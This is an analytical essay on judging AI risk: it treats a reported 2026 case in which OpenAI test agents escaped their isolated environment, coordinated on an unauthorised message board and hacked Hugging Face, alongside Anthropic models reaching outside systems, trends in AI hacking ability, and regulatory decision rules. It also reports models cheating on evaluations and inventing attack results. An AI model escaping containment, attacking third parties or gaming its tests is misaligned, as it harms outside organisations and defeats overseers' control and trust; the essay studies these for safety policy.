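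Later safety researchers could not find Heinrich's original data. A more basic objection is that minor and major accidents often have different causes. Suppose that over a decade a factory has 3,000 slips, each with a 1 in 3,000 chance of killing someone, and ten gas leaks, each with a 1 in 10 chance. It should expect two deaths, one from slips and one from leaks. Halving the number of slips would cut the number of accidents by almost half, but expected deaths would only fall to 1.5. Preventing every gas leak would reduce expected deaths to one, while barely changing the number of accidents.

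After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Similarly, thousands of cases of chatbots inventing legal citations are little evidence of whether AI agents will break into a power company. The precursor method avoids this mistake by tracing how each event could have become worse.

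### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. This is the best-documented near miss in AI so far, though it was also an incident, because it harmed an outside company.

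Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone there knew whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified the agents as its own. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

About 1,200 OpenAI agents used a message board that nobody had authorised. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). At OpenAI's request, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and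 collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, whereas early accounts had said they were after the answers.

The known harm was small. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes limited financial harm and no physical injury. Hugging Face also had to spend time fighting the attack, and safeguards on other companies' models hindered that work. Its staff first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, then switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as Fortune (2026) reported in July.

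An analyst who wanted to treat the break-in as a precursor would begin by listing what could have prevented serious harm:

| Safeguard | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Filters that block dangerous hacking requests | OpenAI had switched them off for the test |
| Isolation from the internet | Failed |
| Monitoring by OpenAI | Did not alert the company during the attack |
| Hugging Face's defences | Let the agents in, but detected the intrusion |
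| The agents' aims | Seem to have been limited mainly to the test |

The next step would be to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, but this is not yet possible for AI agents. Plants have tested thousands of pumps, so the NRC can estimate how often one fails. There are no comparable figures for how often agents like these would pursue a more destructive aim, or carry on after their developer tried to stop them. One analyst might put the chance of serious harm at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 10,000, and nobody could tell from the break-in alone which was closer.

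### The responses

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", published a 37-page technical report, and changed how it trains and tests models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI responded much better than Babcock & Wilcox did after Davis-Besse. But its first repairs were not enough, because in September another research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

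California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Arnold and Llerena argue that the state's reporting law may not have required OpenAI to disclose the attack.

By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Its powers are in dispute because some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the EU's AI Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

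### A path to serious harm, or an unusual test?

There is a good case that unusual conditions caused the break-in. OpenAI had told the agents to exploit software and had switched off the filters that would normally stop them. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that the models were doing the kind of task they were built for, and that some people think it is a mistake to say they had "gone rogue". None of these conditions apply to ordinary chatbots, so the break-in is weak evidence that they will attack companies.

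AI companies fairly routinely switch off a model's protections to learn the most it can do. They repeat this with each new generation, usually before anyone outside the company has seen the model. Better isolation should make an escape less likely each time, but models' greater ability to find flaws should make it more likely. If the second effect is larger, the risk of escape will rise even though the public never uses these models.

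The conditions also resemble those a criminal could create by removing the safeguards from an open-weight model. The agents in July had a narrow aim, which probably limited the damage, but a criminal would choose a different one. In August 2026, according to Trowers & Hamlins, hackers linked to China used up to eight autonomous agents at once against Taiwan's government and took more than 2,500 personnel records. That attack shows that people can easily give agents the harmful aim that was missing in July, although it does not show what the same hackers could have done with OpenAI's more capable prototype.

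A second set of cases makes it harder to attribute such incidents to one unusual prototype. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test sessions. It found that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a company that helped run the tests had left them connected. Anthropic called this an "operational failure".

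Both sides can cite these cases. The models did not have to break out of anything, and because they had been told they were offline, they may have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. The cases are therefore weaker evidence of harmful intent, but a mistaken attack can do as much damage to the organisations affected as a deliberate one.

Models reached three organisations in 141,006 sessions, or one for every 47,000. They could do so only in sessions with internet access, so the rate in those sessions may be much higher. If only 1% of the sessions had access, it would be one for every 470. Anthropic seems to have found these cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, so other developers that have not searched their records may have similar ones.

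Before July, METR had reported that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. Most of this cheating does no harm outside the test, so developers could easily come to see it as a nuisance, much as NASA came to see damaged O-rings. But if developers treated every case as a warning of disaster, they would waste much effort and soon stop paying attention.

As a middle course, METR has proposed that companies log all such events and investigate the most serious ones in depth to learn what motivated the behaviour and how training produced it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that independent researchers would ideally carry out or review the investigations. This would give the AI field reports like those the NRC's analysts started with. Researchers would still have to learn how often each safeguard fails, and much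 of that evidence will come from tests. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress a week after Hugging Face's disclosure, would require developers to report some dangerous events, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill exempts those that occur during structured testing.

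## What capability trends can forecast

The break-ins of 2026 show what some AI models have already done, but a regulator also has to prepare for models that nobody has built yet. The usual method is to give each new model the same kind of test, draw a curve through the results and extend it. For hacking, most of these curves track the length of the tasks that the best models can complete. So far they have predicted the direction of progress well, but they have been bad at predicting how fast it would happen.

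### How a time horizon works

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes human experts. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. A model then tries each task six times. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. One way to write such a curve is:

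P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, an 80% chance at 30 minutes and a 20% chance at eight hours. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Two published horizons are therefore comparable only if they use the same success rate.

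The curve also smooths over very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always completed about a third of the tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, and never completed another third.

To get a trend, researchers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

h = h₀ × 2^(m/D)

where h₀ is the horizon at the start, m is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time.

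If all the human timings were wrong by the same factor, every horizon would be wrong but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower.

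### The AI Security Institute's cyber trend

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, applies this method to hacking. In its tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained targets. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every eight months, and it published that figure the next month in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Two models released that April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored well above both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

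AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. This cap makes recent models look less capable than they are, but without it they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

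The long end of the scale depends on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. The curve is also based on a small number of models. However, dropping any one model from the data before Mythos Preview gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate of 4.7 months did not depend on any single model.

By May the test had become too easy to measure the limits of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so these results show that both models can do very long tasks.

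### Why two models do not make a trend

In AISI's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Eight hours is 480 minutes, so the number of doublings between the two is:

log₂(480/16) ≈ 4.9

This takes about 39 months at eight months per doubling and about 23 months at 4.7 months per doubling, so the trends implied a date of either the end of 2028 or August 2027. Mythos Preview was solving every task of that length by May 2026, less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5 appeared.

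This comparison slightly overstates the surprise, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model at the time. But even if the best model had a horizon twice as long as Sonnet 4.5's, the faster trend would still have taken about 18 months. A perfect score on six tasks is also weaker evidence than a measured eight-hour horizon, though a model with a horizon of under an hour seems very unlikely to have achieved one.

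AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend, and it did not conclude that the doubling time had fallen again, to two months or less. Both models came out in the same month, so they are close to a single observation in time. Identifying a trend takes observations at different times, and in April a one-off jump would have looked the same as a faster pace.

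The two possibilities lead to different forecasts. Suppose the best models have an eight-hour horizon today. Reaching 160 hours, about a working month, would take 4.3 more doublings. That would take about 20 months if Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and the old pace of one doubling every 4.7 months resumes, or about 10 months if the pace is now twice as fast.

Individual measurements are also noisy. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that METR's error ranges for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, although the later model was obviously better. The trend in METR's data is clear over several years but much vaguer over several months.

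### What a bigger budget does to the trend

The trend changed again when AISI ran its models with much larger token budgets. In its *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon of the best models from about two hours to about 14. This sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, so changing the test settings made as much difference as about 13 months of progress at the February pace.

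The two-hour figure seems low given Mythos Preview's perfect record on the longest tasks. A fitted horizon can be much shorter than the longest task a model has solved if the model also fails some shorter ones, and AISI used a different fitting method in this analysis.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If a test with a small budget showed a doubling every five months, a slope 60% steeper would mean a doubling about every three. This is because the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, where new models differ most from old ones.

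More computing power helps most on tasks where a model can check its own work, such as hacking, where an attack clearly succeeds or fails. It doesn't help everywhere. On a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget.

### Lyptus, METR and newer estimates

Researchers outside government have found similar rates. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports a June 2025 estimate that cyber horizons were doubling about every five months. At the time, the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, later tested models on 291 hacking tasks with help from ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In Lyptus's tests,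 raising the token budget from two million to ten million increased the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours.

METR's tasks cover software work more broadly, and it originally found that models' time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks, and the choice of tasks mattered a good deal. The estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 longest tasks.

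| Estimate | Type of task | Models counted from | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Hacking | Not comparable | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Not comparable | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Hacking | 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Hacking | 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 2019 | 6.5 months |
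| METR, January 2026 | Software | 2023 | 4.3 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 2024 | 2.9 months |

In both the Lyptus and the METR data, the doubling time is shorter for periods that start later. This could mean that progress has been speeding up, although those periods also contain fewer models. The agreement between the hacking and software trends is only somewhat reassuring, because the two skills overlap and the studies tested many of the same models.

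In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced the harder set of tasks behind METR's newest figures. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse when the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Much of hacking is closer to work whose results can be checked, but choosing a victim and deciding what to do with stolen data depend more on judgement.

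One forecast based on these curves seems to have been too low, even though it allowed for some acceleration. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster describes extending METR's long-run trend to the end of 2026, which gave a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours. The forecaster raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave only a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours, the length of a working week. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

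Forecasts can also overestimate progress. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, written early in 2026, argued that the fast pace came from developers spending more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that training took up a sizeable part of their computing budgets. METR found that an exponential fitted better than the other curves it tried, but every exponential trend ends eventually, and a curve that will later flatten looks almost the same in its early stages. So far there is little sign of a slowdown, since doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year.

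### Epoch AI's review of Mythos

In the spring of 2026, people publicly disputed whether Mythos Preview was a real jump in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to settle the dispute in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by combining about fifteen hacking tests into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

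Most of those tests measure exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. An attacker also has to find the flaw, and the evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 organisations, including companies with early access to Mythos Preview, recorded serious flaws at a rate 262% above their 2025 average. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and a large search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

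Curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, was a harder test. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI tools on the code, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. In practice, Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That may still matter a lot, because people with limited time have to check what a model reports.

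Part of the dispute arose because people were discussing different versions of the model. Some early comparisons used an unfinished version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners was clearly better.

### Open-weight models and the time to prepare

Defenders can use the trend in the best closed models to forecast how soon a capability will exist. To forecast how soon anyone can use it without safeguards, they also need to know how far open-weight models lag behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June. It roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on long attacks against simulated networks.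 Lyptus found a similar lag of 5.7 months.

AISI warned that its July result did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. A joint British and American assessment later that month gave reason to doubt that they would. It tested Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, on 41 recent flaws in web browser software. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Kimi K3 could not gain full control with any of the flaws, while the best closed models did so with about 20.

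The next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, largely caught up. Its developer released the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that it matched Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so a model comparable to Mythos Preview became freely available about seven months after Mythos Preview was announced in April.

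Most defenders had less time than that. Only organisations that Anthropic selected could use Mythos Preview to search their own systems, and once a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix and every user has to install it. The lag also doesn't apply to attackers who trick or steal their way into a closed model, as the spies behind the 2025 campaign that Anthropic disclosed did.

Faster progress at the frontier doesn't lengthen the warning before open-weight models gain a capability. If the doubling time is 4.7 months and the lag is four to seven months, the best open-weight model has a horizon about 36% to 55% as long as the best closed model's. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, the range would drop to about 20% to 40%. Open-weight models would look much further behind, but they would still gain any particular capability four to seven months after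 closed models.

Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. At list prices, AISI's long simulated attack cost about $85 a run with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model made the least progress.

### From simulated networks to real ones

AISI's short tasks each test one skill. To test whether models can combine skills, AISI built simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The best known, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose steadily with computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

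Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A later version finished it in six of ten attempts and also solved a second range, an attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten.

These networks were easier targets than most real ones. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Suppose instead that each of 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a security team that would stop the attack. A model that completes every step in the simulation would then succeed only about 19% of the time (0.95³²).

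AISI has since made its tests harder. Zero Energy, its hardest range, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models solved it in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing power. Thesis9 also cautions that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and that there was still no security team watching.

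Models have improved least at avoiding detection, which is also the skill these tests measure least. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, but the success rate at evading defences rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

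Scores can also be too high because models cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating makes a particular skill harder to measure, but a score inflated this way may still indicate risk, because much of a hacker's skill is finding ways in that nobody intended.

Real attacks partly test forecasts based on capability trends. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the AI did most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations but got into only a few. Woodward and Rogoyski note that it also exaggerated and invented results, so people had to check them. Like the NCSC, they find that attackers have so far relied on familiar weaknesses. Zero Energy and the break-in at Hugging Face raise some doubt about how long that will last.

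Attackers also need a reason to attack and a way to profit from it. If an attempt costs $50 in computing power and only one in 1,000 succeeds against ordinary companies, each success costs $50,000, which a single large ransom would cover. But a criminal gang also has to negotiate with victims and launder the money, and a model that hacks better does not remove those limits. Cheaper attacks will matter most to people who already have a motive but lack the skill or the staff. Spies already have the skill and the staff, so they may gain mainly by handling more targets at once.

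Security professionals tend to be less alarmed than governments. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep. He called Mythos a real technical advance but said the official response "is not substantiated by what we actually know" about its effect in practice. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) similarly reports that, for early users, good results still depended on people who could direct the model and check its work. Both articles appeared in May 2026, before any model had solved Zero Energy without human help.

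Defenders have the same tools, and sometimes get them first. The security company Palo Alto Networks, whose report Epoch AI cites, said that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, so a rising score alone doesn't show which side will win. Much depends on how quickly organisations install fixes. A company that patches within days benefits when AI finds a flaw, while a hospital that patches once a year may be worse off, because attackers can use the published fix to locate the flaw.

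### Does progress stay continuous?

Every forecast in this section assumes that the next model will be only somewhat better than the last. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adopts this as a working assumption called approximate continuity, under which general AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If this holds, developers can test their safety methods on today's models, fix what fails, and prepare for the capabilities that could plausibly come next rather than for an arbitrarily powerful system.

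The assumption concerns inputs, so progress can still be very fast in calendar time if inputs grow quickly. Mythos Preview may be an example. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the model fits the trend given its size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break. A regulator who had counted on the old pace would have been just as surprised whether or not the model itself was a break. Something similar could happen if AI speeds up research, as METR thinks it has begun to do at Anthropic.

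On Epoch AI's index, the jump equaled about seven months of ordinary progress. That is much smaller than the leap DeepMind's paper leaves out of consideration, in which one new model would make most existing safety work irrelevant. But it was as long as the lag AISI had measured between open and closed models.

Gradual progress in skills can also produce sudden changes in what a model can accomplish. A model that completes each step of a 32-step attack with 90% reliability finishes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 98% reliability, it finishes about 52% of the time. The results for OpenAI's models fit this pattern. On Irregular's separate network attack challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, so someone who followed only these separate skills would have expected a small improvement. But on Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in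 every completed run.

If continuity fails, tests of the current model would no longer be a reliable guide to the next. A safeguard that worked on one model might not work on its successor, and developers would learn this only after training the successor. Tests would also be too far apart. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a developer that tests every six months will find it has grown about 2.4 times between tests. If the doubling time is half that, it will have grown nearly six times. Even testing every release might miss a jump. AISI had already tested one version of Mythos Preview when a later version doubled the success rate on The Last Ones, from three attempts in ten to six.

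## How much evidence to require before acting

Regulators have to choose between acting and waiting, even though forecasts of AI capabilities can be wrong by months or years and a lack of observed harm may be weak evidence of safety. People usually take precautions without being certain they are needed. They insure houses that will probably never burn down, because the premium is small compared with the cost of losing the house. How much evidence a government should require about an AI risk likewise depends on what it would lose by acting needlessly and what it would lose by acting too late.

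### A threshold from the costs of error

Suppose a harm would cause a loss L and has a probability p of occurring. A precaution costs C and averts a fraction r of the loss. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected cost is C plus the loss that remains, p(1 − r)L. The precaution is worth taking when:

C + p(1 − r)L < pL

p > C/(rL)

For example, suppose a hospital group could spend £1 million on backup systems that would halve the £100 million loss from a ransomware attack. The threshold for buying them is an attack probability of 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2%. If the probability is 3%, the group should buy the backups, even though there is a 97% chance that no attack will come and the money will look wasted.

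The threshold depends heavily on r, the share of the harm that the precaution would prevent. If attackers can get the same help from another model, restricting one model prevents very little. When r falls from 0.5 to 0.02, the threshold in the example rises from 2% to 50%, and when r is below 0.01 the precaution costs more than it saves even if the attack is certain. This is a good reason for policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that AI models add to what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises.

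C also has to include losses beyond the money spent on compliance. If a regulation keeps a useful model away from people who repair software, C should include the harm from flaws they would have fixed. The decision rule also doesn't account for who bears the burden and who benefits, and it gives a small chance of ruin the same weight as any other equal expected loss, although many people would pay extra to avoid ruin.

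Its largest omission is that people disagree about p. The 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discusses a months-long forecasting tournament held in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a record of accuracy put it at 0.38%. If a precaution had a threshold of 2%, the typical expert would take it and the typical forecaster would not, even if they agreed about every cost.

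This disagreement matters less when a precaution costs little. If the precaution in the example cost 0.05 instead of 1, its threshold would be 0.1%, and both groups' medians would be well above it. So it often helps to ask how low the probability would have to be for a policy to be a mistake, because people can find that easier to agree on than the probability itself.

### Irreversible choices

The threshold rule assumes that the regulator decides once. But a regulator can often wait and learn more, which is especially valuable if one of the options can't be undone. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* established this independently in 1974. For example, cutting down a forest can't be undone, so someone who is unsure can leave it standing and decide next year. The value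 of keeping a choice open is called option value.

Releasing an open-weight model is a similar choice. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. Releasing it would bring benefits worth 10 if it is safe and do damage worth 80 if it is not. Releasing it today has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80, or 1, which looks slightly better than keeping it private. But suppose a year of testing would settle whether the model is dangerous and reduce the benefits by a fifth, to 8. The developer would then release the model only if it was safe, for an expected value of 0.9 × 8, or 7.2.

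The answer can be the opposite for a closed model. If the developer could limit the damage to 10 by switching the model off when harm appeared, releasing it today would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, or 8, which is more than the 7.2 from waiting.

Precautions can be irreversible too. The economist Robert Pindyck showed in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000) that this favours delay, whereas irreversible harm favours acting early. Suppose a safety system has an unrecoverable cost of 4 and a 10% chance of averting a loss of 50. Buying it now is worth 0.1 × 50 − 4, or 1. If waiting a year would reveal whether the danger is real, and the system could still avert 40 of the 50, waiting is worth 0.1 × (40 − 4), or 3.6, because the system would be bought only if the danger were real. But if most of the harm would come during that year, so that the system could then avert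 only 10, waiting would be worth only 0.6, and it would be better to buy the system now.

Irreversibility supports acting early when the harm is hard to undo and will come soon, and waiting when the precaution is hard to undo and evidence will come soon. Both sides of the AI debate can therefore cite irreversibility. Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to argue for acting early. Its engineers designed it for a small, trusted community, and in 1988 a student's runaway program compromised 5–10% of the connected machines within a day. By the time the internet was a commercial network, its weaknesses were very expensive to remove. However, a government that had imposed security standards in 1975 might have locked in bad ones. The value of waiting also depends on learning something in the meantime, which may not happen for some AI risks.

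### Values in deciding when evidence suffices

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgments when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to judge whether it is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's examples were a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. People would want much more certainty that the drug was safe than that the buckles were sound. If he is right, scientists can't decide whether an AI model is dangerous without making value judgments, even if they leave the decision about what to do to politicians.

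Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this answer, and said that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value.

Jeffrey's advice is useful for regulators even if Rudner was right. A testing body that reports a 10% chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon tells a minister more than one that reports "no significant evidence" that it could. The second statement may only mean that the test was too weak, as with the small medical trials. But testers have to make some judgements before they can estimate a probability, such as whether an answer with one wrong step counts as help. A tester who fears missing a danger will count more borderline answers than one who fears a false alarm,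 so their report should explain how they decided.

### The precautionary principle

Precautionary principles are meant to settle in advance what a government should do when the evidence is incomplete. The weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this form, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Few people would reject this principle, which rules out demanding certainty before acting but does not specify how much evidence is enough.

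Strong forms of the precautionary principle also shift the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, holds that people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that the activity's proponents, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. If this rule were applied strictly to AI, a developer would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it.

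The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Regulation creates risks of its own, so the principle rules out the regulation as well as the activity. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. For example, releasing an AI model that can find software flaws might help criminals, while withholding it might leave hospitals with flaws it would have found, and nobody can prove that either course is safe.

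The philosopher Daniel Steel, who defends precaution, gives a reasonable answer to this in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a precaution has to pass the same test as the activity it restricts, so a remedy that threatens comparable harm does not qualify. That avoids the paralysis, but regulators must then compare the harms on both sides, much as they do under the threshold rule. Sunstein also accepts special precautions against catastrophes, including some whose probability nobody can estimate.

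### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a powerful model if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Newsom said regulation had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had argued that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. That autumn, seventeen researchers wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that highly committal policies should require a high standard of evidence.

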